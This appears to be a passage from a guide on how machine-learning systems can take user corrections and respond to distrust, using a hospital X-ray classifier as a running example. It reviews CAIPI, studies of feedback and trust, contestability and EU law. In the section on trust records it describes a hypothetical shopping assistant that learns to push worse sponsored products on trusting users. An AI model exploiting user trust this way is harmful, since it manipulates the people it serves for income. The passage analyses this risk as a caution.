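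The researchers counted 331 suggestions:

| Type of suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" |
| Give a word more or less weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 5% | Treat a first and last name as one item |
| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
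| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Allow rules that contain "not" |

A form that let users enter only the correct folder would have lost all of these remarks, but a program could not have acted on all of them either. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about half, and that half of those would require common-sense knowledge that is hard to obtain. For example, to act on the remark that an email came from the company's chairman, a program would need to know who the chairman was.

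The students disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of the emails. They were right on 22% of the emails and wrong on 6%, judging by where the emails' owner had filed them, so roughly one correction in five was a mistake.

Some complaints were about the explanation, not the model. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword. The classifier had used every word in the email, but the explanation listed only a few. Before changing a model in response to a complaint, a developer should check that the model has the fault the user described.

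### How CAIPI uses a corrected reason

In active learning, a program chooses the unlabelled examples that would teach it most and asks a person to label them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended this to explanatory interactive learning, in which the program also explains each prediction and the user can correct the explanation. Their algorithm, CAIPI, works as follows:

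1. **Query.** The program trains a model on the labelled examples it has, then selects an unlabelled one, typically one the model is unsure about.
2. **Prediction.** The model predicts a label for it.
3. **Explanation.** A separate method finds the parts of the example that most affected the prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which varies the parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.
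4. **Correction.** If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, she marks those parts. If both are right, she does nothing.
5. **Counterexamples.** For each part she marked, the program makes several copies of the example with that part changed and the label left as it was. If she marked two parts and the program makes five copies for each, it gains ten counterexamples.
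6. **Retraining.** The program adds the example and its copies to the training data, trains the model again and returns to the first step. It stops when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

CAIPI's main addition to active learning is to have users correct the model's reason when its prediction is right for the wrong reason, since a label cannot fix that error. Users are not asked to correct the reason when the prediction is wrong.

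### A right finding for a wrong reason

Suppose a very simple classifier looks at two features of an X-ray. One is whether the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall, a sign of collapse. The other is whether the corner contains the text that portable scanners print. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the classifier calculates a score:

score = *w*₁ × edge + *w*₂ × text + *b*

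A positive score means a collapsed lung and a negative score means a healthy one. Training minimizes *w*₁² + *w*₂², the sum of the squared weights, while requiring a score of at least 1 for every collapsed lung and −1 or less for every healthy one.

The training set contains a scan of a collapsed lung from a portable scanner and a scan of a healthy lung from a fixed one. Either feature alone would separate them, so training gives both the same weight, with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −1.

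The program now shows the radiologist another collapsed lung from a portable scanner. The classifier labels it correctly, but the explanation shows that the text counted as much as the lung. She marks the text as irrelevant. Confirming the label alone would have changed nothing, because the old weights already fit this image. The program then makes a copy of the image without the text and labels it "collapsed". The copy must score at least 1 from the lung alone, so retraining raises *w*₁ to 2 and lowers *w*₂ to 0.

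| Image | Edge | Text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, portable scanner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy lung, fixed scanner | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Counterexample: collapsed lung, text removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New image: healthy lung, portable scanner | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Before the correction, the classifier could not classify a healthy lung on a portable image, but afterwards it does so correctly. Teso and Kersting explain why this works in general for classifiers of this type. If an image and its altered copy both end up with a score of exactly 1, the feature that differs between them cannot be contributing to the score.

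Text is easy to erase from an image, but a program would struggle to remove blur or the effect of a patient lying down, so in those cases the hospital needs real images. In this example, adding one image of a healthy lung from a portable scanner to the original training set would have produced the same final weights as the counterexample.

### Tests with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting used a program that simulated the user to test whether correcting a model's reasons improves the model. In one test, they added a small grey patch to a corner of each of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The patch's shade matched the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so a model that relied on the patch would fail the test. Without corrections, a neural network was right on 48% of the test pictures. Accuracy rose to 82% when the program supplied one counterexample,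 with the patch randomised, for each training picture.

More counterexamples raised accuracy above the 85% achieved by an alternative method, which penalizes the model during training whenever its output is sensitive to pixels the user has marked as irrelevant. This method needs access to the model's internal calculations, whereas counterexamples work with any model that can learn from examples.

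A second test used small colored grids whose labels fitted two rules equally well, so the labels alone did not identify the user's intended rule. The simulated user corrected explanations according to one rule or the other. These corrections steered a classifier that tends to rely on a few features toward the chosen rule, but had little effect on one that spreads weight across many. The second classifier could represent both rules but was poorly suited to learning rules that depend on only a few features, so the benefit of correcting explanations depends partly on the type of model.

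The simulated users never made a mistake and marked every irrelevant part. In the clothing test, they also corrected every training picture, which no radiologist could do by hand. But if the text is always in the same corner, an engineer could apply a radiologist's single objection to the whole training set by covering that corner in every image.

### What students concluded from the explanations

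Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 students on a course about deep learning. It described a program learning to classify tiny black-and-white images, which were positive if both top corners were white. The students saw three sessions of five rounds, which differed only in their explanations. In every session the program made the same predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

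| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations ended on the right rule | Explanations never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program learn to classify images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Bad explanations made most students distrust a program whose latest answers were right, and fewer of them wanted further evidence. Their distrust was reasonable, since a program that uses the wrong rule may fail on the next image. The study was small, and each student saw all three sessions, so the contrast between them may have strengthened the students' reactions. The students also only watched, so their answers show how people react to explanations, but not how correcting a model themselves affects their trust.

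### Later methods

Later work has applied the idea in more settings. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) cites a version of CAIPI for medical images, and *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) uses corrected explanations to reduce bias in image classifiers.

Another approach suits opaque models whose inputs mean little to a user. A simple model that people can read imitates the opaque one, and the user edits the simple model instead. The program then generates examples that reflect her edits and retrains the opaque model on them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) say the main difficulty is translating the edits back into the opaque model, because they may not correspond to anything in its inputs.

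Users can provide two obvious kinds of training information for systems that explain their output in words. They can compare two explanations, and the developer can train the system to produce the kind users prefer, as developers commonly do with language models. Or they can mark the specific statement that is wrong. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), a survey of systems that recommend products from text and images, discusses both only as directions for future research.

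The second kind of feedback, a marked error, is closer to CAIPI and gives the developer something to verify. A preference shows which explanation someone liked better but not what was wrong with the other, and it can reward an explanation for being persuasive. However, a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so training it to state a better reason could leave the answer's real cause in place.

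### What giving feedback does to trust

People generally want to be able to correct a system, and they are more willing to use an imperfect one if they can adjust it. But Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that correcting a system lowered users' trust in it.

In one experiment, 153 people checked 90 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 photographs. Depending on the group, the accuracy of the boxes rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Some participants deleted and redrew wrong boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed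 their answers were for the researchers.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that fixing an error takes more effort than approving a right answer, so people remember the errors better. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rise in accuracy was also scripted, so participants' corrections didn't cause it.

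The two groups differed in what they did and in whether they thought the system was learning. The 2026 study tested these two differences separately with 107 people, including some from the earlier experiment, and kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Whether people believed the system was learning made no significant difference. Those who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. The evidence that corrections reduce trust in this task therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

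Honeycutt and colleagues then tried a more subjective kind of correction. A program classified passages from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most. Some participants edited the list of words, some corrected only the subject, and some gave no feedback. In two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

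The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to subjectivity. Whether a box contains a face is a fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words are most relevant, so editing the words may feel more like teaching than correcting mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to an objective or a subjective version of the same task. The tasks also differed in length, in material and in whether the program explained its output.

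In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied both whether people saw explanations and what feedback they could give. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a model had classified as being about hockey or baseball. Some saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. For feedback, some could correct the label, some could name the words the model should use, and some could give none. The model was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

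With the weaker model, explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, while either kind of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. People therefore trusted the model least and were most frustrated when they saw its bad reasons but couldn't give feedback. With the stronger model, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect alone, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who got no explanation and gave no feedback.

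These results do not directly contradict the 2020 face experiment, because everyone in that experiment at least judged whether each output was right, whereas Smith-Renner and colleagues compared giving the model feedback with giving none. They also told participants that the model would use their feedback after the 20 emails, so some may have rated the better model they expected to get. Even among people who gave the weaker model no feedback, 47% expected it to improve.

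After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the weaker model. Corrected labels raised its accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and suggested words raised it by 9.7. Both figures come from a model that was trained on only 16 emails and had a lot of room to improve.

It is safest for the hospital to assume that asking the radiologist for corrections may reduce her trust somewhat, so the request should have a purpose beyond making her feel heard. The hospital should not make her redraw the outline of every error. If it asks her for a reason, it should show her the classifier's reason first. It should also tell her that the model won't change until the next version, since she may otherwise assume it is already learning.

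### One user or everyone

Whether a correction should apply to one person or to all depends on what it corrects. In a shopping system, "I don't like wool" should change only that customer's recommendations, whereas "This coat isn't wool" corrects a fact about the product and should change recommendations for everyone.

Email folders are closer to the first case. In the 2007 study, both the students and the algorithms disagreed with the emails' owner 22% of the time, which suggests that the owner knew something nobody else could see. A collapsed lung, by contrast, is a fact about the patient. If the hospital adapted the classifier separately to each radiologist, two of them could receive different findings for the same image, and a radiologist who tends to miss certain findings might train the classifier to miss them too. The hospital could still personalise how prominently it displays a warning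 to each radiologist.

### At once or after review

In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tested a program that applied users' corrections immediately. People sorted Enron emails into folders and could add, delete or reweight the keywords behind each prediction. When they applied a change, the program retrained and highlighted in red every email whose predicted folder had changed.

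The researchers compared the resulting classifiers with ones trained on the same emails and the owners' folders, but without keyword feedback. Keyword feedback improved accuracy for about 60% of the 30 participants whose data survived. The largest gain was 54 percentage points and the largest loss was 46. Average accuracy across all 30 was about 30% with keyword feedback and 29% without it.

Part of the problem was that the classifier started with only 50 emails, so a single new example could greatly shift the boundaries between folders. Of the 43 participants, 12 complained that a small change had moved far too many emails, and 16 complained that the program had learned too little. Several wanted a way to make it unlearn, and participants were more likely to use the undo button when a change had sent many emails to the wrong folder.

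A model can reasonably learn from a correction immediately when errors do little harm and the user can see the result and reverse it. None of these conditions holds for an X-ray classifier, where one radiologist's correction could alter findings for patients she never sees. The hospital should collect corrections, have someone confirm them, train a new version and test it on images not used in training. It should adopt the new version only if accuracy improves on images from portable machines without falling on images from fixed ones, and it should keep the old version in case it has to revert.

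### Mistaken and malicious objections

Challenges need review because they are too unreliable to use as labels. At the challenge rates used earlier, if a program reversed the label each time the radiologist objected to a finding, 44% of the new labels would be wrong for portable images and 75% for images from fixed scanners. Her objections are useful for choosing which images to examine, but the labels should come from a confirmed diagnosis.

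A program can also question a correction that looks inconsistent. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank, which points out the conflict when a user gives different labels to two very similar examples. The user can then change either label or keep both. *Talking Back* also suggests letting her explain the difference, for instance by saying that some property is much larger in one example than in the other. The developer would then know which feature the model is missing.

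When nobody can tell whether a correction is right, the program can give it less weight. Teso and Kersting suggest doing this for counterexamples from non-experts.

Someone might also file false objections on purpose, perhaps to discredit a product or to make it ignore a certain kind of case. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) describes a method by Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe that can learn from partly malicious feedback. At each step, the program proposes a model and the user either accepts it or points out a mistake. The method allows for an adversary who chooses the worst possible wrong answers, provided each piece of feedback is more likely to be right than wrong.

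An open system may not meet that condition. Suppose honest users file 100 objections, of which 80 are right. If one person adds 70 false ones, only 80 of the 170 objections, or 47%, are right. A program should therefore limit how much any one account can contribute, and record who made each objection so that a developer can remove that person's corrections. In a hospital, where staff log in and a second reader can check the image, honest mistakes are probably the larger problem.

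### When to collect portable images

If the radiologist finds one wrong label in the training set, the hospital should correct it. But if the classifier has misread one new image from a portable scanner, adding that image with the right label will rarely fix a general weakness. If 1,000 of the 20,000 training images were from portable scanners, one more would increase their number by only 0.1%.

The hospital should collect portable images when the errors form a pattern and the training data could explain it. To check for a pattern, it can take a random sample of portable images, including findings she accepted, and confirm the diagnosis for each. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 9 out of 30. If its true error rate were 10%, as on fixed scanners, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about once in 500 samples. A single error would be no evidence of a difference, since at that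 rate the classifier would make three errors on average.

The hospital should also find out when the weakness began, because training data can stop resembling current cases, a problem known as concept drift. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that users may notice when a system in use starts to perform worse. If the hospital has bought new portable scanners since the supplier trained the classifier, it needs images from those scanners, and more images from the old ones might not help.

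To check whether more data would help, an engineer can train one version of the model on half of the existing portable images and another on all of them. If the second version is clearly more accurate on portable images, collecting more will probably help. If accuracy is about the same, the cause of the errors may be the text in the corner, faulty labels or a loss of detail that more data can't restore.

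The new images should include healthy and collapsed lungs from many patients, not only the images the radiologist challenged. A classifier trained only on challenged images would be learning from an unusual selection of cases, and might get worse at the ones it used to get right. Radiologists should label the images without seeing the classifier's finding, so that its mistakes do not influence their labels. The hospital should set some of the images aside for testing.

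The decision could go into a separate entry linked to her trust record:

```json
{
  "responds_to": {
    "trustor": "radiologist 4",
    "trustee": "X-ray classifier, version 2",
    "situation": "image from a portable scanner"
  },
  "cause_found": "too few portable images in training data",
  "evidence": { "random_sample": 30, "wrong": 9 },
  "remedy": "collect and label portable images",
  "applies_to": "all users",
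  "status": "collecting",
  "approved_by": "head of radiology"
}
```

A program can use the `status` field to show her what has happened to her complaint. Version 2 of the classifier is right on only 70% of portable images, so the warning beside each finding should stay until a tested version replaces it.

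## Handing over the decision, and whether to restore trust

Collecting portable images and training a new version may take months. Until then, the hospital can act on the radiologist's distrust by giving the classifier a smaller part in decisions about patients.

### Responses that accept the distrust

| Response | Scanner case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The classifier gives no finding when it is unsure | Radiologists read more images without help |
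| Act with less autonomy | On portable images, the classifier suggests which are urgent but does not reorder the queue | An urgent patient may wait until someone approves the suggestion |
| Pass the case to a person | A second radiologist reads the image | The second reader may simply agree with the classifier |
| Record an objection | Her disagreement stays attached to the finding | It may go unread |
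| Open an appeal | A reviewer who can change the report settles the dispute | The answer may come after treatment has begun |

A program can decide the clear cases, abstain on a band of uncertain ones and pass those to a person. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, which is called classification with a reject option. Suppose the classifier is highly confident on 400 of 1,000 portable images and right on 360 of those. It is right on 340 of the other 600. If it abstains on those 600, its remaining findings are right 90% of the time, as on fixed scanners, but radiologists have to read 600 images unaided.

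The method works only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated, and Knowles and colleagues note that modern neural networks are often overconfident. A classifier trained on few portable images may assign high confidence to findings it gets wrong. The hospital should check the 90% figure against confirmed diagnoses and let the radiologist forward images that the classifier did not.

Recording an objection is easy, but it can achieve very little. Credit rating agencies let people add a Notice of Correction of up to 200 words to their credit reports. Knowles and colleagues know of no automatic processing of these notices, and warn that a notice can draw attention to the entry it disputes. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study with a similar criticism of Canada's federal register of AI systems, which lets the public see the systems but not contest them. An objection in the hospital's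 records therefore needs a named person who must answer it by a set time.

### What must travel with the case

A second reader who receives an image marked "disputed" does not know what the dispute is about or what evidence would settle it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", advice on how to get a different result next time. A rejected loan applicant who learns that she should pay off a debt has recourse. If she would have repaid the loan anyway, she needs a way to show that the rejection was wrong.

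Common explanations seldom show this. An explanation might reveal that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which makes no sense. That proves the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but its decision about her could still be right. A heat map might show that the classifier relied on text in the corner of an X-ray, but the lung could still be collapsed.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence:

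- **Equally good models disagree.** Suppose the supplier trains ten versions of the classifier in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and all ten score equally well. On one image, seven report a collapsed lung and three a healthy one. Whichever answer the image supports, at least three versions are wrong. If nobody has a reason to prefer the version in use, the chance that it is wrong about this image is therefore at least about 30%.
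- **The input was wrong.** The file might belong to another patient with the same name. The person contesting the decision should be able to see the data and run the model again with corrected values.
- **The model lacked relevant evidence.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce her handwritten drafts. A radiologist might have yesterday's X-ray.

Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the versions may all share a mistake. Missing evidence is also hard to handle automatically. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more errors on average when it has more evidence, but a real classifier has no input for extra evidence such as yesterday's X-ray, so a person has to decide how much that evidence matters.

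*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a person makes the final decision with a machine's advice, anyone who contests the decision also needs to know how that person used the advice. The case should therefore include the radiologist's own reading and state whether she made it before seeing the classifier's.

```json
{
  "case": "image 20417",
  "question": "Is the lung collapsed?",
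  "system": "X-ray classifier, version 2",
  "finding": "collapsed lung",
  "situation": "image from a portable scanner",
  "other_versions": { "collapsed": 7, "healthy": 3 },
  "inputs_checked": ["patient identity", "scanner type"],
  "objection": {
    "asserted_by": "radiologist 4",
    "own_reading": "healthy",
    "read_before_finding": true,
    "reason": "The line is a fold of skin."
  },
  "extra_evidence": ["X-ray from the previous day"],
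  "assigned_to": "radiologist 7",
  "may_change_report": true,
  "answer_due": "2026-10-05T15:20:00Z",
  "outcome": null
}
```

Radiologist 7 should read the image before opening the rest of the file, since both the finding and the objection could influence the reading. The file omits how much radiologist 4 trusts the classifier in general, because radiologist 7's job is to judge the image.

### How appeals fail

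Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which a person can fail to get a meaningful challenge to an automated decision:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | A lender rejects an application without a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The applicant hears "insufficient credit history" but cannot check it | Access to her data and a way to test other inputs |
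| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A required appeal process |
| Forum without standards | Reviewers decide as they like | Published criteria |
| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the file | A duty to correct it |

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. The challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained some evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. Six of the eight challenges that failed despite evidence concerned online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, shields from liability.

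These figures do not show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart acknowledges that people with strong cases may be more likely to sue and to get evidence. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and the coding rule may have widened the gap. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Challengers with specific claims probably had better cases to begin with.

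People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, however well the appeal process is run. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, make this point about scores that companies and governments assign without telling people. A patient may also not know that a classifier has analyzed her X-ray. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends notice in plain language, easy filing, and impartial review by a set deadline, and says providers should not be able to refuse reviewers access to the record. Dwork and Minow would match spending on such procedures to the risk of harm, so a disputed X-ray would justify more spending than a disputed film recommendation.

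### What EU law provides

In the scanner case, the EU's AI Act would mainly help the radiologist, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would mainly help the patient.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. This duty does not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it along with the other requirements in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product safety laws. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of products under those laws, so the later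 date would probably apply to an X-ray classifier.

Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The article probably does not cover a finding that a radiologist properly reviews, although the EU's highest court gave "decision" a broad meaning in a 2023 case about credit scores. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest should include access to all three kinds of evidence they describe. That is their interpretation, and the regulation gives little detail on how to contest a decision.

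The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. In Vorniceanu's interview *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned that companies could justify automation merely by designing a service to depend on it. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

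### The case for reducing misplaced distrust

Suppose version 3 of the classifier is right on 90% of portable images, but the radiologist still overrides it as often as before. If she is right on 80% of images by herself, her distrust now causes avoidable errors. Assume there are only two possible findings and her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They then disagree on 26% of images, with the classifier right on 18% and her right on 8%. If she always followed the classifier, she would be right 90% of the time. If she chose at random whenever they disagreed, she would be right 85% of the time and make 50 more wrong findings per 1,000 images.

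This is an example of the track-record argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the main support for "preemptionism". On that view, the judgment of a more reliable authority should replace a person's own reasons, because combining the two can only make the result less reliable.

Lange rejects preemptionism because even a reliable authority can overlook something a user knows, and because an opaque system gives her no reasons to replace the ones she abandons. Specialists who always defer may also lose the skill to notice its errors. He proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

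- The question lies outside the area where someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system may not have considered.

Distrust is therefore reasonable when a system has not met the conditions for authority. Lange thinks few current systems meet them, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. The radiologist's distrust of version 2 satisfied at least the second condition, since she had seen repeated errors. Her distrust of version 3 may satisfy only the fourth, when she knows something about a particular patient.

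A defender of the track-record argument could reply that people easily believe they know something the machine missed. The hospital can test whether Lange does by checking her disagreements with the classifier against confirmed diagnoses. In the example, she does better than the classifier only if she is right in more than 69% of them (18 out of 26). If she is, her overrides are worth keeping; otherwise, patients are getting fewer correct diagnoses because of them, and she should override the classifier less often.

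### Distrust of a reliable system

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can reasonably distrust an AI system even if it is accurate. In one example, a program estimates people's risk of future illness, and a health insurer uses the estimates to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a customer could still reasonably distrust this arrangement because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate her risk, even if it never does so. She might also think that no machine should make such a decision.

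Their central premise is that distrust concerns how someone uses a system, including who has power over whom, so a list of the system's good properties cannot oblige anyone to trust it. They also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risks, which people take by their own decisions, from dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the program, but the customer had no say and faces a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so it makes little sense to ask her to trust the program.

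Paaßen and colleagues treat only some distrust as healthy. They judge it partly by what the distrustful person relies on, because a person has to trust one thing to doubt another. For example, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may be relying on her experience with the disease. The researchers also cite experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, but acknowledge that distrust can make people reject true information.

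The most serious objection is that people lose the benefits of a good system while they hesitate. Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust to include unease that a person cannot yet explain, so an institution could wait indefinitely for it to pass. They reply that AI's history of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies taking time to consider each new use. This reply is more convincing for decisions about insurance premiums than for decisions about collapsed lungs, where a delay could kill someone.

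Some of the conflict disappears once a record specifies whom or what the user distrusts. The customer might believe the program's estimates and distrust only the insurer, in which case better accuracy figures would be irrelevant. Her view that no machine should set premiums is an objection to using the system. It isn't distrust in the sense of a negative expectation, because it doesn't involve expecting anything to go wrong. A program should store this objection separately and pass it to whoever decides how the insurer uses the system.

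### Systems that distrust people

Knowles and colleagues trace some public distrust of AI to systems that treat people as suspects. They focus on people subject to a system's decisions, such as loan applicants, not on professionals like the radiologist.

Their argument starts with the losses from errors. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but may hardly notice when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Let *D* be the lender's loss from a default and *R* the loss it assigns to refusing a good borrower. As with challenged findings, the lender minimises its expected loss by lending only if the probability of repayment is above *D* / (*D* + *R*). This threshold is 0.5 if the losses are equal and 0.9 if *D* is nine times *R*. At a threshold of 0.9, the lender would refuse 100 applicants who each had an 80% chance of repaying, although about 80 of them would have repaid.

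The next premise is that people come to resent and distrust whoever distrusts them. In Britain, faulty accounting software reported money missing from post offices, and more than 700 of the people who ran them faced prosecution. Mistaken distrust can also reinforce itself. If a lender refuses someone a loan, she cannot show that she would have repaid it, and landlords or employers may hold her low credit score against her.

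As a remedy, Knowles and colleagues borrow the philosopher Jason D'Cruz's idea of "humble trust", which requires people in power to doubt their own distrust and care about the harm it does. A lender could look for other evidence about people without bank accounts, such as phone records. It could randomly approve some applicants near the threshold to learn whether they repay, or let a person decide those cases.

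The theory is plausible, but Knowles and colleagues report no experiments that test it. They present it partly to explain why people prefer human decision makers even when a system is more accurate. Yet human loan officers also fear defaults, so a strict threshold cannot fully explain the preference. Greater trust also costs the lender money, since about 20 of the 100 applicants would default if all of them received loans.

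The theory still suggests that the hospital should let the radiologist override a finding first and explain later. If she had to justify every override as a possible mistake, she might feel distrusted and override less often, even when she was right.

None of these arguments justifies making a higher trust score the goal. If she doubts version 3 because she remembers version 2, the hospital should show her the new accuracy figures and let her test it on images she chooses. If she still overrides it, the hospital should check how often her overrides are correct before asking her to defer more.

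### How a trust record could harm the user

The information that helps a program respond to distrust also reveals which users are easy to persuade. For example, a shopping assistant might earn $6 when a user buys the product that is best for her and $10 when she buys a worse, sponsored one.

| | Wary user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying the best product if shown it | 60% | 90% |
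| Chance of buying the sponsored product if shown it | 20% | 90% |
| Expected income from showing the best product | $3.60 | $5.40 |
| Expected income from showing the sponsored product | $2.00 | $9.00 |

An assistant that maximised income would show the best product to wary users and the sponsored one to trusting users. It could learn this pattern from sales, without anyone programming it to exploit trust.

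In the hospital, a supplier that wanted a high acceptance rate could send doubtful findings to the radiologists who rarely override them. A manager might hold a radiologist's distrust against her at a performance review, or a lawyer might use the record to show that she doubted a finding and followed it anyway. If she feared this, she might stop reporting her doubts, and the hospital would miss errors she could have caught.

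Companies have already shown an interest in similar information. Dwork and Minow describe a patent Airbnb acquired for a system that infers personality traits from sources such as blogs and social networks, then uses them to calculate a person's trustworthiness. Airbnb said it was not using the software. Dwork and Minow also cite a survey in which 74% of Facebook users did not know how to find out how the company had categorised their interests. Users could have just as much trouble finding a record of how readily they trust.

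### Consent, access, retention and correction

Consent offers limited protection at work. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, but an employee may not feel able to refuse her employer. The radiologist should be able to dispute a finding and get a second reading without letting a program estimate her trust. Companies might also need consent less often. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a warning from the privacy group noyb that the member states' position would presume companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, which would generally remove the need for consent.

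Limiting who sees each part of the record would protect her even if she had consented to all of it:

| Who or what uses the record | Information needed |
|---|---|
| The radiologist | Everything in it, including estimates and how the program used them |
| The second reader | The image, the finding, her objection and her reasons |
| The supplier's engineers | Disputed images and confirmed diagnoses, without her name or the patient's |
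| Hospital managers | Totals for the department |
| The program that selects evidence | The complaint and the type of image |

The last row excludes the estimate of her trust, which the program does not need to select accuracy figures. Without it, the program has less information it could use to target trusting users. A system that adapts its explanations to a user's trust would need the estimate, which is a reason to require stronger evidence that adapting them helps.

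The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the member states' position would let an organisation treat requests as excessive if it can show an abusive intention. The example it gives is a series of near-identical requests sent solely to cause harm. An ordinary request to see one's trust record would not resemble this.

Old records are useful for comparing versions of the classifier, but they do not have to identify her forever. The hospital could keep her name while version 2 is in use and her objections remain open, then retain only department totals. Removing only her name may not be enough, because in a department with three radiologists, colleagues could probably recognise her from her shifts or wording.

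She also needs to be able to correct the record. If she rejects an estimate that a program inferred from ten overrides, the program should act on her statement and mark the estimate as disputed. She should not be able to delete accurate counts of her overrides, but she should be able to correct wrong ones. If a colleague made three of the ten while she was still logged in, the program should remove those three and recalculate the estimate. If it only attached her explanation, it would go on using the wrong number, which is the weakness of the credit agencies' notices.

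## Testing whether the response helped

After showing the radiologist the accuracy figures for each type of scanner, the hospital could ask her to rate her trust in the classifier again. A higher rating would not show that the figures had helped. Version 2 is still wrong on 30% of portable images, so if her rating for those images rose from 2 to 6 out of 7, her trust would probably be worse calibrated.

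In most research on explanations, participants rate their trust in a model and researchers count an increase as a success. Miller objects that the researchers usually don't know whether participants should trust the model.

### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Miller sets out what a study needs in order to test whether an explanation improves trust:

- **A measurable task.** Participants do something that they can do well or badly.
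- **Risk.** They know that they will lose something if they trust a bad system or distrust a good one. In a laboratory, this could be a bonus payment or points in a game.
- **A choice.** They can decide whether to rely on the system. A study that measures only stated trust can do without this.
- **Varied trustworthiness.** The researchers make the system better or worse by a known or estimated amount, and measure trust at each level.

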